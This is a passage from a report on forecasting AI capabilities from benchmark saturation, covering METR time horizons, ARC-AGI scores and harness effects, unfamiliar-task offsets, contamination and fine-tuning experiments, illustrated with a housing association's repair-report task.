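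Near a 50% success rate, a difference of 8 percentage points corresponds to roughly half a doubling of the horizon, or about two months if horizons double every four months. If a job has six more messy features than METR's average task, AI might therefore become able to do it a year later than its length suggests, although this extrapolates beyond the data. Success rates improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, they rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. Messiness seems to cause a fixed delay, and progress on messier tasks showed no sign of a plateau.

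Comparisons between fields are less certain. Kwa and colleagues conclude that horizons can differ by a large factor between fields, and they expect different values for research mathematics, computational biology and law. A shorter horizon is less of a problem for a forecast than slower growth. If a field's horizons are ten times shorter but grow equally fast, the field is 3.3 doublings, or 13 months, behind. If they also take twice as long to double, the gap keeps widening.

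Growth rates seem to differ between sets of tasks, even within software. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. However, SWE-bench's task lengths are people's estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would take, and METR's contractors took much longer than estimated on the easiest tasks. Underestimating these tasks makes early models look worse than they were and growth look faster. A project's maintainers also might not accept code that passes SWE-bench's automatic tests.

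METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called METR's own task suite nearly saturated, even though the January 2026 version has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. Measuring a long horizon requires many tasks of about that length, and in May METR described its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new results, also warns that some models appear late or not at all. Forecasts that extend the trend to months-long projects, including forecasts about AI research itself, are extrapolating from measurements that are reliable only up to about two working days.

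### Human time from model results

Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. In *BRIDGE* (2026), Liu, Gala and colleagues infer the times from the results of models instead. They estimate a difficulty for every individual task from which models solved it and which didn't, much as Ho and colleagues did for whole benchmarks. METR's tasks then show how difficulty relates to human time:

log(human time) = constant + slope × difficulty

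The relation accounts for 81% of the variation among METR's tasks, and each unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26. Liu and colleagues applied it to benchmarks whose tasks METR had not timed. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the recorded time of the first person or team to solve the challenge. By this method, horizons doubled about every six months, and the best models of 2025 had horizons of about two hours. These results aren't fully independent support for METR's trend, because the method uses METR's timings to convert difficulty into human time.

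BRIDGE lets a forecaster estimate how long a saturated benchmark's tasks take humans without hiring anyone, if models' results on individual tasks exist from before it saturated. It can't do this for an untested task, because it has no model results. Liu and colleagues also asked two language models to estimate human times from task descriptions. On Cybench, these models ranked the challenges in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. For the repair reports, timing a few newcomers for an afternoon would be more reliable.

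As tasks got longer, success also fell more gradually on GDPval's office tasks than on software tasks. This implies a longer wait between the first useful results and near-optimal performance.

### From half-hour tasks to a full day's work

A saturation date can then yield a forecast for longer tasks. Suppose a benchmark's tasks have a median length of 30 minutes. Their lengths follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms follow a bell curve) with a standard deviation of two doublings, so about two thirds of the tasks take between 7.5 minutes and two hours. The horizon doubles every four months.

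Suppose first that a model solves every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The score is 50% when the horizon is 30 minutes. It reaches 90% when the horizon passes the length that 90% of the tasks fall below, which is about three hours (1.28 standard deviations, or 2.56 doublings, above the median). That takes 10 months. The horizon reaches eight hours after four doublings, or 16 months, so models can do half of all eight-hour tasks about 6 months after the benchmark saturates.

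In reality, success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. The table's "gradual" columns use METR's curve, with an 80% horizon one fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

| Months after a score of 50% | Horizon | Benchmark score, abrupt | Benchmark score, gradual | Eight-hour tasks solved, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 minutes | 50% | 50% | 8% |
| 10 | 3 hours | 90% | 77% | 30% |
| 16 | 8 hours | 98% | 87% | 50% |
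| 18 | 12 hours | 99% | 90% | 58% |
| 31 | 100 hours | 100% | 98% | 90% |

With a gradual decline, the benchmark reaches 90% after 18 months instead of 10, because models still fail some short tasks. By then they can do more than half of the eight-hour tasks. Near-optimal performance on those tasks takes much longer, another 13 months.

The forecast for eight-hour tasks therefore depends heavily on the success rate the job requires. An association that checks every result could start using a model for these tasks before the half-hour benchmark saturates. If it wants to use the results unchecked and needs nine out of ten to be correct, it has to wait about a year after saturation. Both estimates assume that an eight-hour task is no messier than the benchmark's tasks and is longer only because it involves more of the same kind of work.

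### One step that nobody has taken

The arithmetic changes when one step is much harder than the rest. If a model gets each of 99 steps in a job right 99.9% of the time and the remaining step right 3% of the time, it completes 2.7% of such jobs. Perfecting the 99 routine steps would raise this only to 3%. Forecasting when models will do such a job therefore requires estimating the difficulty of the one hard step.

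FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly models can master steps that seem very hard. The best score rose from about 5% at launch in July 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% in September 2026. On the curve in *A benchmark is a sensor*, going from 5% to 95% takes about 29 points of general ability. At 14 points a year, that should have taken just over two years, until August 2027, but models needed only 14 months. Some of the rise may come from Epoch AI's corrections to the problems, but mathematical ability clearly also grew faster than general ability.

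Epoch AI also has a set of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Under a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them, or 3%, though someone who saw Tier 4 saturate could reasonably have expected rapid progress on open problems in mathematics.

The formula for the delay shows that a plausible guess would have been far off. Suppose a forecaster had judged the Erdős problems to be 10 points harder than Tier 4, with the same slope of 0.22 and the same offset. The model's 97.6% on Tier 4 would then imply about 82% on the Erdős problems. It actually scored 3%, which implies that they are about 33 points harder. That estimate is rough because it rests on only 2 successes, and a larger budget might have produced more, but luck could not reasonably bring the gap down to 10 points.

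The two sets differ in how their problems were chosen, though a forecaster going by subject alone would have called them similar because both consist of research mathematics. Whoever wrote a Tier 4 problem knows the answer, so at least one person has managed every step. An Erdős problem is in the set because nobody is known to have solved it. Some of these problems may have stayed open only because few people tried them, and models may solve those early. Presumably everyone who worked on the others has failed, and it isn't certain that all of them can be solved, so the highest possible score is also unknown.

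Human time doesn't help with open problems, since METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts and an open problem has none. BRIDGE has a similar gap, because Liu and colleagues had to leave out the Cybench challenges that no model had solved.

The date for the Erdős problems is correspondingly uncertain. At 14 points a year, models would take 28 months to gain the 33 points they need to match their Tier 4 score, reaching it in January 2029. At Tier 4's pace, where models gained the equivalent of about 30 points in 14 months, they would take 15 months, reaching it in December 2027. Both dates assume that the Erdős problems vary in difficulty only as much as the Tier 4 problems do. Open problems probably vary more, in which case models will solve a few more of them soon and the last ones much later. Likewise, a model may sort nearly all of the association's repair reports well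 before it can help with the leak that three contractors couldn't find.

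## ARC-AGI: tasks made to be unlike the training data

A task that is easy for people can be hard for a model because it is far from the training data, as the housing association's job codes are. So far this report has used an invented offset of 5 points for those codes. The ARC-AGI benchmarks give some idea of how large real offsets are and how long they last, because their designers try to make tasks as unfamiliar to models as possible while keeping them easy for people.

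### Grids and games

The AI researcher François Chollet released the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019, alongside his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. A high score on a single task, such as playing Go, may only show that the developers had plenty of training data for it.

Every puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one pair of an invented example, the first grid contains a red square, a blue L and a green ring, and the second contains only the ring, with its hole filled in yellow. In another pair, the only shape with a hole is a purple frame in a different corner, and again only that shape remains, with its hole filled in yellow. A person soon sees the rule and can apply it to a new grid.

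The rules rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and it gives too few examples for a model to find statistical patterns in them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, keeps the official test puzzles private.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions or explanation of what counts as winning. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

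*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the games, reports that people can solve all of them. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The average tester does much worse, with a score of about 48% on the public games by OpenAI's estimate. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (actions of the median successful person / actions of the model)²

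A model scores 25% on a level if it needs twice as many actions as the person did, and zero if it never finishes the level. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

### From launch to the latest scores

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Early score | about 20% (2020) | 3.0% (May 2025) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
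| Later score | 98% (February 2026) | over 90% (July 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

For five years, making language models larger did little to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1. The early score of 20% came from a contest entry that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 contest, systems that trained briefly on each puzzle's own examples reached 53.5%. Reasoning models then raised the score further. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024 and cost thousands of dollars a puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90% a year later for about $12 a puzzle, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98%.

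Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in December. The December figure comes from a small news site and is less certain than the September one, which ARC Prize published itself.

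### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same private games with a different harness (the software around a model in a test). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses differ. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to carry the model's private reasoning over from one move to the next and to condense the conversation when it grows too long.

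OpenAI had pointed out the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. On the example curve with a slope of 0.22, that gain equals about 6 points of ability, or more than five months of progress at 14 points a year.

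GPT-6 Astra's score depended more on the harness than on how much the model reasoned. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the many reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

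A forecaster needs the Standard scores to measure growth from model to model. The Provider Adapter scores may better predict what a model will do in a job, since OpenAI uses the same settings in its products. The choice between the two harnesses hardly matters for the repair reports, because each report fits in one short prompt.

### What each version predicted about the next

The time people take to solve the puzzles can be used to forecast when models will solve them. People take ten times as long over an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle as over an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, which is 3.3 doublings. If models' time horizon doubles every four months, they should reach 90% on ARC-AGI-2 about 13 months after reaching it on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2025, so the forecast for ARC-AGI-2 would be January 2027. Models reached 90% by July 2026, at least six months earlier than forecast.

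The o3 preview scored just short of 90% on ARC-AGI-1. Someone who counted that as saturation would have used the slower doubling time of about seven months, which Kwa and colleagues published a few months later. That puts 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, about four months too late.

ARC Prize's testers tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, or ten minutes a game. That is one doubling longer than an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which gives a forecast of November 2026 for the saturation of ARC-AGI-3. Models reached 90% in September on the Provider Adapter harness, but on the Standard harness they were still 9 percentage points short in December, if Faisal's figure is right. The forecasts were therefore off by at most about half a year, though this is a single series of benchmarks and the doubling times come from software tasks.

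Using results on software tasks to predict scores on ARC-AGI's puzzles would have failed badly. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of 110 minutes on METR's tasks, meaning it was expected to complete half of tasks that take humans that long. On METR's curve, where the 80% horizon is one fifth as long, such a model should complete about 93% of five-minute tasks. The best score on ARC-AGI-2's five-minute puzzles was 3.0%. Human completion time was useful for comparing successive versions of ARC-AGI because their tasks were fairly similar, but it didn't show how unfamiliar the whole series was to models.

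### Did the skill carry over?

Within a few weeks in early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, 77% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. The first score did not show that the model could learn any simple new rule, since it scored close to zero on the games in ARC-AGI-3. On this evidence, saturation of one version did not carry over to the next, and each new version showed that success on the previous one had been narrow.

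The opposite reading is based on how quickly models caught up. ARC-AGI-1 lasted six years, ARC-AGI-2 at most 16 months, and on ARC-AGI-3 the best Standard score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months. If every version needed a new breakthrough, the intervals would probably not have shrunk like this. A gap between scores on two tests can also mislead. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, called broad knowledge and fluid reasoning "orthogonal", or unrelated, because models scored over 90% on many subjects in MMLU and below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. By July, models had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 as well. The earlier low score showed only that the puzzles were harder for models, and the same ability could still have been improving both scores.

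ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even on games the models could solve, but with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

Short intervals between the saturation of one ARC-AGI version and the next are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. A new version comes out when models have nearly mastered the last one, and developers then train for it because it is well known. Both would shorten the intervals even if no skill carried over. On the day a benchmark saturates, a model may still fail completely at a task that looks only slightly harder. Models will probably improve at that task over the following year if developers have a reason to work on it.

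ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says is due in early 2027, will allow a cleaner test. Models released before anyone outside ARC Prize has seen its tasks can't have trained on them, so their first-day scores will show how much of their success on the games came from general ability.

### Training on similar puzzles

ARC Prize suspects that training on similar puzzles accounts for part of the gains on the first two versions. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, have it solve them, check the answers automatically, and train it on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Once the model has trained on millions of such puzzles, most of the private test puzzles, though unseen, resemble ones it has trained on.

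The evidence in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's puzzle files store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The prompt contained only the numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI, but the model named the right colours. This shows that the model had seen ARC puzzles, but not that Google had generated millions more, since the public puzzles had been online for years.

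Small systems better show how far narrow training can go. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch for an hour and a half only on the puzzles, including the test puzzles with their answers hidden. Vakde reports that it scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The model can't read a sentence, so its 44% is not evidence that it could do any office job. In the 2026 contest, a system built for the format scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 without internet access, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The winning score a year earlier was 24%. A forecaster should keep contest results like these separate from the scores of general models.

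Vakde's results also help to separate a task's difficulty from its distance from the training data, which scores alone cannot do. Vakde's model fell from 44% on ARC-AGI-1 to 7% on ARC-AGI-2, which is equivalent to 11 points of ability on the example curve. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 98% to 77%, which is equivalent to 12 points, though this figure is rough because 98% is so high. The two models had very different training, yet the gap between the benchmarks was about the same for both. The simplest explanation is that ARC-AGI-2's puzzles are harder for any model rather than less familiar.

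ARC-AGI-3 is better protected against such training. Only 25 games are public, and ARC Prize deliberately made the 110 private games different. In an early test, researchers built harnesses after seeing three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. But developers could have built large collections of their own games since March 2026, and outsiders can't tell how much of the rise to 62.7% came from that.

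### Measuring distance

Before ARC-AGI became a target for language models, other researchers had varied how familiar a task was while leaving the work almost unchanged. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the task is common in that text and when the input and correct output are probable. One of their tests was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the message was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable. It also did better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts.

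A 2024 follow-up by McCoy and colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did far better than earlier models, especially on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letters of words instead of the first. But it still did better, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the text was more probable.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks instead. In ordinary arithmetic, 45 + 36 is 81. In base 9, where a column carries over at nine, the answer is 82. Other variants included chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of the programming language Python that counts from one instead of zero. GPT-4 could do many of these variants to some extent, but it was consistently worse at them than at the originals. The researchers checked separately that the models had understood the changed rules.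 Some of the drop could still be because the variants are harder in themselves, since people find base 9 harder too.

Both papers tested models that are several generations old. ARC-AGI-3 is a more current test of unfamiliar rules. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, both on the Standard harness. OpenAI also points to GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends. One win in a game with a well-known predecessor is weak evidence, but it suggests that unfamiliar material no longer stops models as it did in 2023.

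A third approach is to measure how familiar models are with ordinary text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text, so a low value suggests that the model saw similar text in training. In *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild*, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) measured the perplexity of 32 models on billions of tokens from web pages, books and code. For each of 89 benchmarks, they searched for a small set of tokens that high-scoring models predict well and low-scoring models predict badly. Two benchmarks overlap if the same models predict both sets well.

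By this measure, tests of knowledge and reasoning overlap a lot, while coding overlaps least with the other skills. Correlations between scores could not show these differences because they were high for almost every pair of benchmarks, in part due to shared question formats. If the result holds, a saturated coding benchmark should change a forecast for other kinds of work less than the score correlations suggest.

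With 8.45 billion candidate tokens and only 32 models, a few hundred tokens would correlate at 0.8 with any benchmark by chance alone. The method also needs benchmark scores, so it can't be used on an untested task. But a forecaster can apply the same basic idea by measuring a model's perplexity on a few hundred repair reports and on the benchmark's passages. This would show how unfamiliar the tenants' language is to the model, but not how unfamiliar the decision about whom to send is.

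### From a familiarity gap to an offset

When a familiar and an unfamiliar version of a task are equally difficult, the difference in scores gives the offset directly:

offset = (log odds of unfamiliar score − log odds of familiar score) / slope

The log odds of a score s are ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is rescaled so that chance is 0 and the ceiling is 1. With a slope of 0.22, the drop from 51% to 13% on the cipher gives an offset of −8.8 points, which equals seven to eight months of progress at 14 points a year.

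The housing association could run such a test in a week. It would ask a model to choose the right job for each of 200 old reports, once from a list of plain descriptions and once from the association's codes. If the model gets 80% right with the descriptions and 60% with the codes, the offset is −4.5 points, which delays the forecast by about four months.

The gap in percentage points can be misleading. Suppose a later model scores 95% with the descriptions and 88% with the codes. The gap has fallen from 20 percentage points to 7, but the offset is still −4.3. Nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from the curve flattening near the top. To find out whether models are becoming more familiar with a kind of task, a forecaster has to compare offsets, preferably from scores near the middle of the range.

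The offset on the ARC-AGI benchmarks seems to have shrunk. On the example curve, going from 3.0% to 90% on ARC-AGI-2 takes 26 points, but general ability grew by only about 16 in the 14 months that models needed. Going from 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness also takes 26 points, but general ability grew by only 6 or 7 in that period. Some of the difference may come from the assumed slope. ARC Prize found that once a model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Such all-or-nothing success makes the curve steeper, so the same rise takes fewer points. The rest would be a shrinking offset, whether from training on similar games or from models getting better at learning new rules as they go.

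Developers can shrink an offset fastest where a computer can check the answers, because a model can then practise on as many examples as they choose to generate. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, they will do this first where the training data is affordable and the work pays. One housing association's private list of job codes meets neither condition, so no developer will train a model on it. If models are getting better at learning unfamiliar rules from a prompt, the association will benefit anyway. Otherwise the 4.5 points will remain until the association fine-tunes a model on its own old reports.

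## Fine-tuning experiments: lack of practice or lack of ability

Fine-tuning a model on old repair reports helps only to the extent that the model lacks practice. If it gets 60% of the reports right because it has never seen the association's job codes, a few thousand examples may be enough, but they will help much less if it can't work out from a tenant's description what has broken. The score alone doesn't show which problem the model has. Similarly, a high score on a saturated benchmark may come from practice rather than ability. Researchers have tried to separate the two by giving models the practice they lack and testing them again.

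### Equal practice for old and new models

Newer models often score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much of that lead comes from practice. They tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no separate fine-tuning.

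From late 2023, developers' technical reports began to describe methods that amount to practice for known tests. Some developers mixed question-and-answer examples into the training text, and others chose the mixture of text that gave the best benchmark scores. The researchers therefore split the models at November 2023 and fitted this equation:

accuracy = chance + a × max(0, log(computation) − threshold) + lead × newer

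The variable "newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest. At equal computation, the newer models scored 7.3 percentage points higher than the older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. Below the computation threshold, models only guess, and extra computation doesn't raise their scores.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to 0.5 points on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning than newer ones, as one would expect if the newer models had already had similar practice.

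That much training might also make up for a real weakness, so the disappearance of the lead doesn't prove that the lead came from practice. Two further experiments strengthen the case that it did. In the first, fine-tuning only the older models raised their scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, about the size of the newer models' earlier lead. The second changed the format of the questions. In the multiple-choice format, the model sees all the options and picks one. In the "cloze" format, it sees only the question, and its answer is the option it rates as the most probable continuation.

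| Lead of newer models (percentage points) | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

So the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't know more. This argument is weaker for GSM8K, where models write out their own answers and there are no options to remove.

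Practice of this kind would make a benchmark saturate a few months early. On the example curve, a rise from 50% to 57.3% on a test with four options equals 1.9 points of ability, or less than two months of progress at 14 points a year. A rise from 40% to 59% on GSM8K equals 3.5 points, or three months.

These results concern progress at a fixed amount of computation. Developers also spent more on computation over the same period, and the improvement from that remains after equal fine-tuning. The models are now old, and nobody outside the big developers can repeat the experiment on the best current ones.

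### Practice and contamination

Contamination means that a benchmark's own questions or answers have leaked into the training data, as some SWE-bench problems have. Unlike practice on similar questions, which can teach a model something it can use on new ones, contamination may teach it only the answers. The format experiment is evidence against contamination on ARC, because newer models that had memorised the questions should have had a lead in the cloze format too. Fine-tuning on MMLU's practice questions was also enough to remove the lead on ARC and HellaSwag, so the practice needed to resemble only the type of task, not the particular test.

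Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, deliberately contaminated six small models, none with more than 220 million parameters, by training them on the public test questions of HELM-lite, a collection of ten benchmarks that cover subjects such as medicine, law, translation and mathematics. In one experiment, they trained each model on nine of the benchmarks and tested it on all ten. T5-small averaged 87.9% on the nine it had seen and 5.3% on the one it hadn't.

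The individual scores show how misleading a contaminated result can be. The smallest model, with 23 million parameters, scored 98.6% on GSM8K, above the official leaderboard's top score of 95.6%, held by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same model scored 0% on OpenBookQA, the test the researchers had held back. Random guessing among the four options would have scored about 25%, but the model hadn't learned to give an answer in the required form.

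Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that this is the worst case, and they leave open how larger models would behave. The experiment shows that a model can get a near-perfect score with almost no ability. It doesn't show that practice on nine kinds of task is useless for a tenth, because the models only practised recalling particular answers.

A very high score can reveal contamination. The small model scored 90.6 on the translation test, where the best official score was 26.2. Translation scores measure overlap with one reference translation, and even an excellent translator would word many sentences differently. A model that has memorised an answer key also reproduces the key's mistakes, so it can score above the noise ceiling.

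When the score is merely high, a forecaster can write a hundred fresh questions of the same type and difficulty. A much lower score on these suggests contamination. If the score stays high on fresh questions but drops when the format changes, the model has probably had a lot of practice with the original format.

### Rankings before and after practice

If unequal practice distorts scores, it should also make model rankings differ between benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks on subjects from grammar to medicine. They ranked the models on each benchmark before and after fine-tuning every model on that benchmark's training questions.

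They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau. To calculate it, one compares every possible pair of models and subtracts the share that the benchmarks put in opposite orders from the share that they put in the same order:

tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in opposite orders

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Without fine-tuning, the average tau was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks agreed on 76% of pairs of models (if there are no ties). After fine-tuning, the average rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs of models. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average tau for the biggest outlier, a test of factual questions called NQ-Open, rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

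Before fine-tuning, even benchmarks on the same subject often ranked models differently. The average tau between the two mathematics benchmarks was 0.55, no higher than that between mathematics and general question answering. After fine-tuning, the average tau between the two mathematics benchmarks rose to 0.84, and benchmarks on different subjects often agreed nearly as closely as those on the same subject.

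Fine-tuning also increased the share of variance in the scores that a single common component explained, from 70% to 86%. Among Qwen models alone, it rose from 74% to 93%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra components found in other studies may partly reflect which tasks a model had practised. This is evidence for Epoch AI's "deep" account of a single underlying ability, although the ability here is how well a model can do after fine-tuning, not how well it does before.

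The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such a wide range inflates agreement. But the range was the same before and after fine-tuning, so it can't explain the increase. The choice of benchmarks matters more, because the researchers dropped six for anomalies such as too many models failing to improve with fine-tuning, and nearly all of the remaining ones are multiple-choice. The result may therefore not hold for long tasks that involve tools, or for tasks on which training helps little.

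The forecaster benefits mainly when choosing a model. Amin's results suggested that it matters whose model saturated a benchmark, and equal practice should make it matter less. An association that plans to fine-tune a model can therefore pick one that did well after fine-tuning on some other task. It may be able to choose among base models just by how well they predict ordinary text before fine-tuning, since rankings on that measure agreed with rankings after fine-tuning at an average tau of 0.78. The average was only 0.51 for models with instruction training, which teaches them to follow requests.

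Benchmarks that rank models identically can still saturate at different times. Suppose two benchmarks have the same slope and difficulties of 130 and 160, and both rank every model by its general ability. Their tau is 1, but if ability rises 14 points a year, they saturate more than two years apart. Equal fine-tuning makes it easier to predict which model will master the target task first, but to predict when, the forecaster still has to estimate how hard the task is.

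### Predicting a skill from weaker models

Fine-tuning can also help estimate the date. Scores on some tasks stay flat and then rise suddenly, as they did on arithmetic in the GPT-3 series. The point where they start to rise is called the point of emergence.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that models begin to improve on a task at a lower level of capability if they are fine-tuned on it, and at a lower level still with more examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw the same effect on MMLU. Models began to improve at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of training computation without practice, and at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about a twentieth as much, after 64,000 practice questions.

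Snell and colleagues turned this shift into a forecast. They used two equations, with prediction loss as the measure of a model's level:

score = slope × max(emergence point − loss, 0) + floor

emergence point = k × (log of number of examples)^α + constant

The floor is the score from guessing. The researchers took a model with 3 billion parameters at several stages of its training and fine-tuned each version on different amounts of data. They fitted both equations jointly to the resulting scores. Then they reduced the number of examples in the second equation to the handful that fits in a prompt, to predict the loss at which an untuned model should start to succeed. They tested this forecast on larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

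On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within the researchers' margin of 0.1 on the loss scale. To see how far ahead the method could reach, they removed the strongest of the 3-billion-parameter versions and repeated the forecast from weaker ones:

| Benchmark | How much more computation the first successful model had used |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
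| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

At the rate training computation grew from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a 4.3-fold increase takes about a year and a 1.9-fold increase about five months. The longer figures are somewhat generous, because one forecast for GSM8K failed even though another, made from weaker models, succeeded.

The researchers tried a harder case with Meta's Llama 2 and APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. They forecast that emergence would most likely come at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because no larger Llama 2 trained on the same data exists.

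After emergence, the example curve also takes 17 months to rise from 10% to 90%. A forecast of emergence a year ahead could therefore give well over two years' warning of near-optimal performance, but the 17 months depend on the assumed slope.

The housing association could use a simple version of this method by fine-tuning a cheap model on 100, 400 and 1,600 old reports and testing it each time on reports it hasn't seen. If the score climbs steadily, the untuned model mostly lacked practice. If it stays flat, the job is probably beyond that model, or the records are too inconsistent to learn from.

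A fine-tuned model's score has to be compared with the score from always giving the most common answer, because fine-tuning quickly teaches a model which answers are common. On GSM8K, always giving the most frequent answer in the training set scores 2.6%. If 40% of the association's jobs go to a plumber, a model that has learned only to send a plumber scores 40%, which would look like progress over an untuned model's 30%. Much paid work combines many skills, and Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for such tasks.

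### How far practice on one task carries over

Models now get much of their practice through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. A model that saturates a mathematics benchmark may have become better at reasoning in general, or only at mathematics. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly show that this training helps with similar tasks, but that the benefit shrinks quickly as tasks become less similar.

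*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.2 in other fields. Results varied widely between models. Twelve of the 18 got worse in other fields, but eight also got worse in the fields they had trained on, and one gained 24 points in other fields.

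The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment in which they trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy in mathematics, one in coding, and one in subjects such as law and medicine. None of the three improved significantly on the other fields taken together. Training on mathematics helped with coding but made the model worse at questions on law, finance and medicine. When they repeated the mathematics training with a different base model, that model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, so some spillover is possible.

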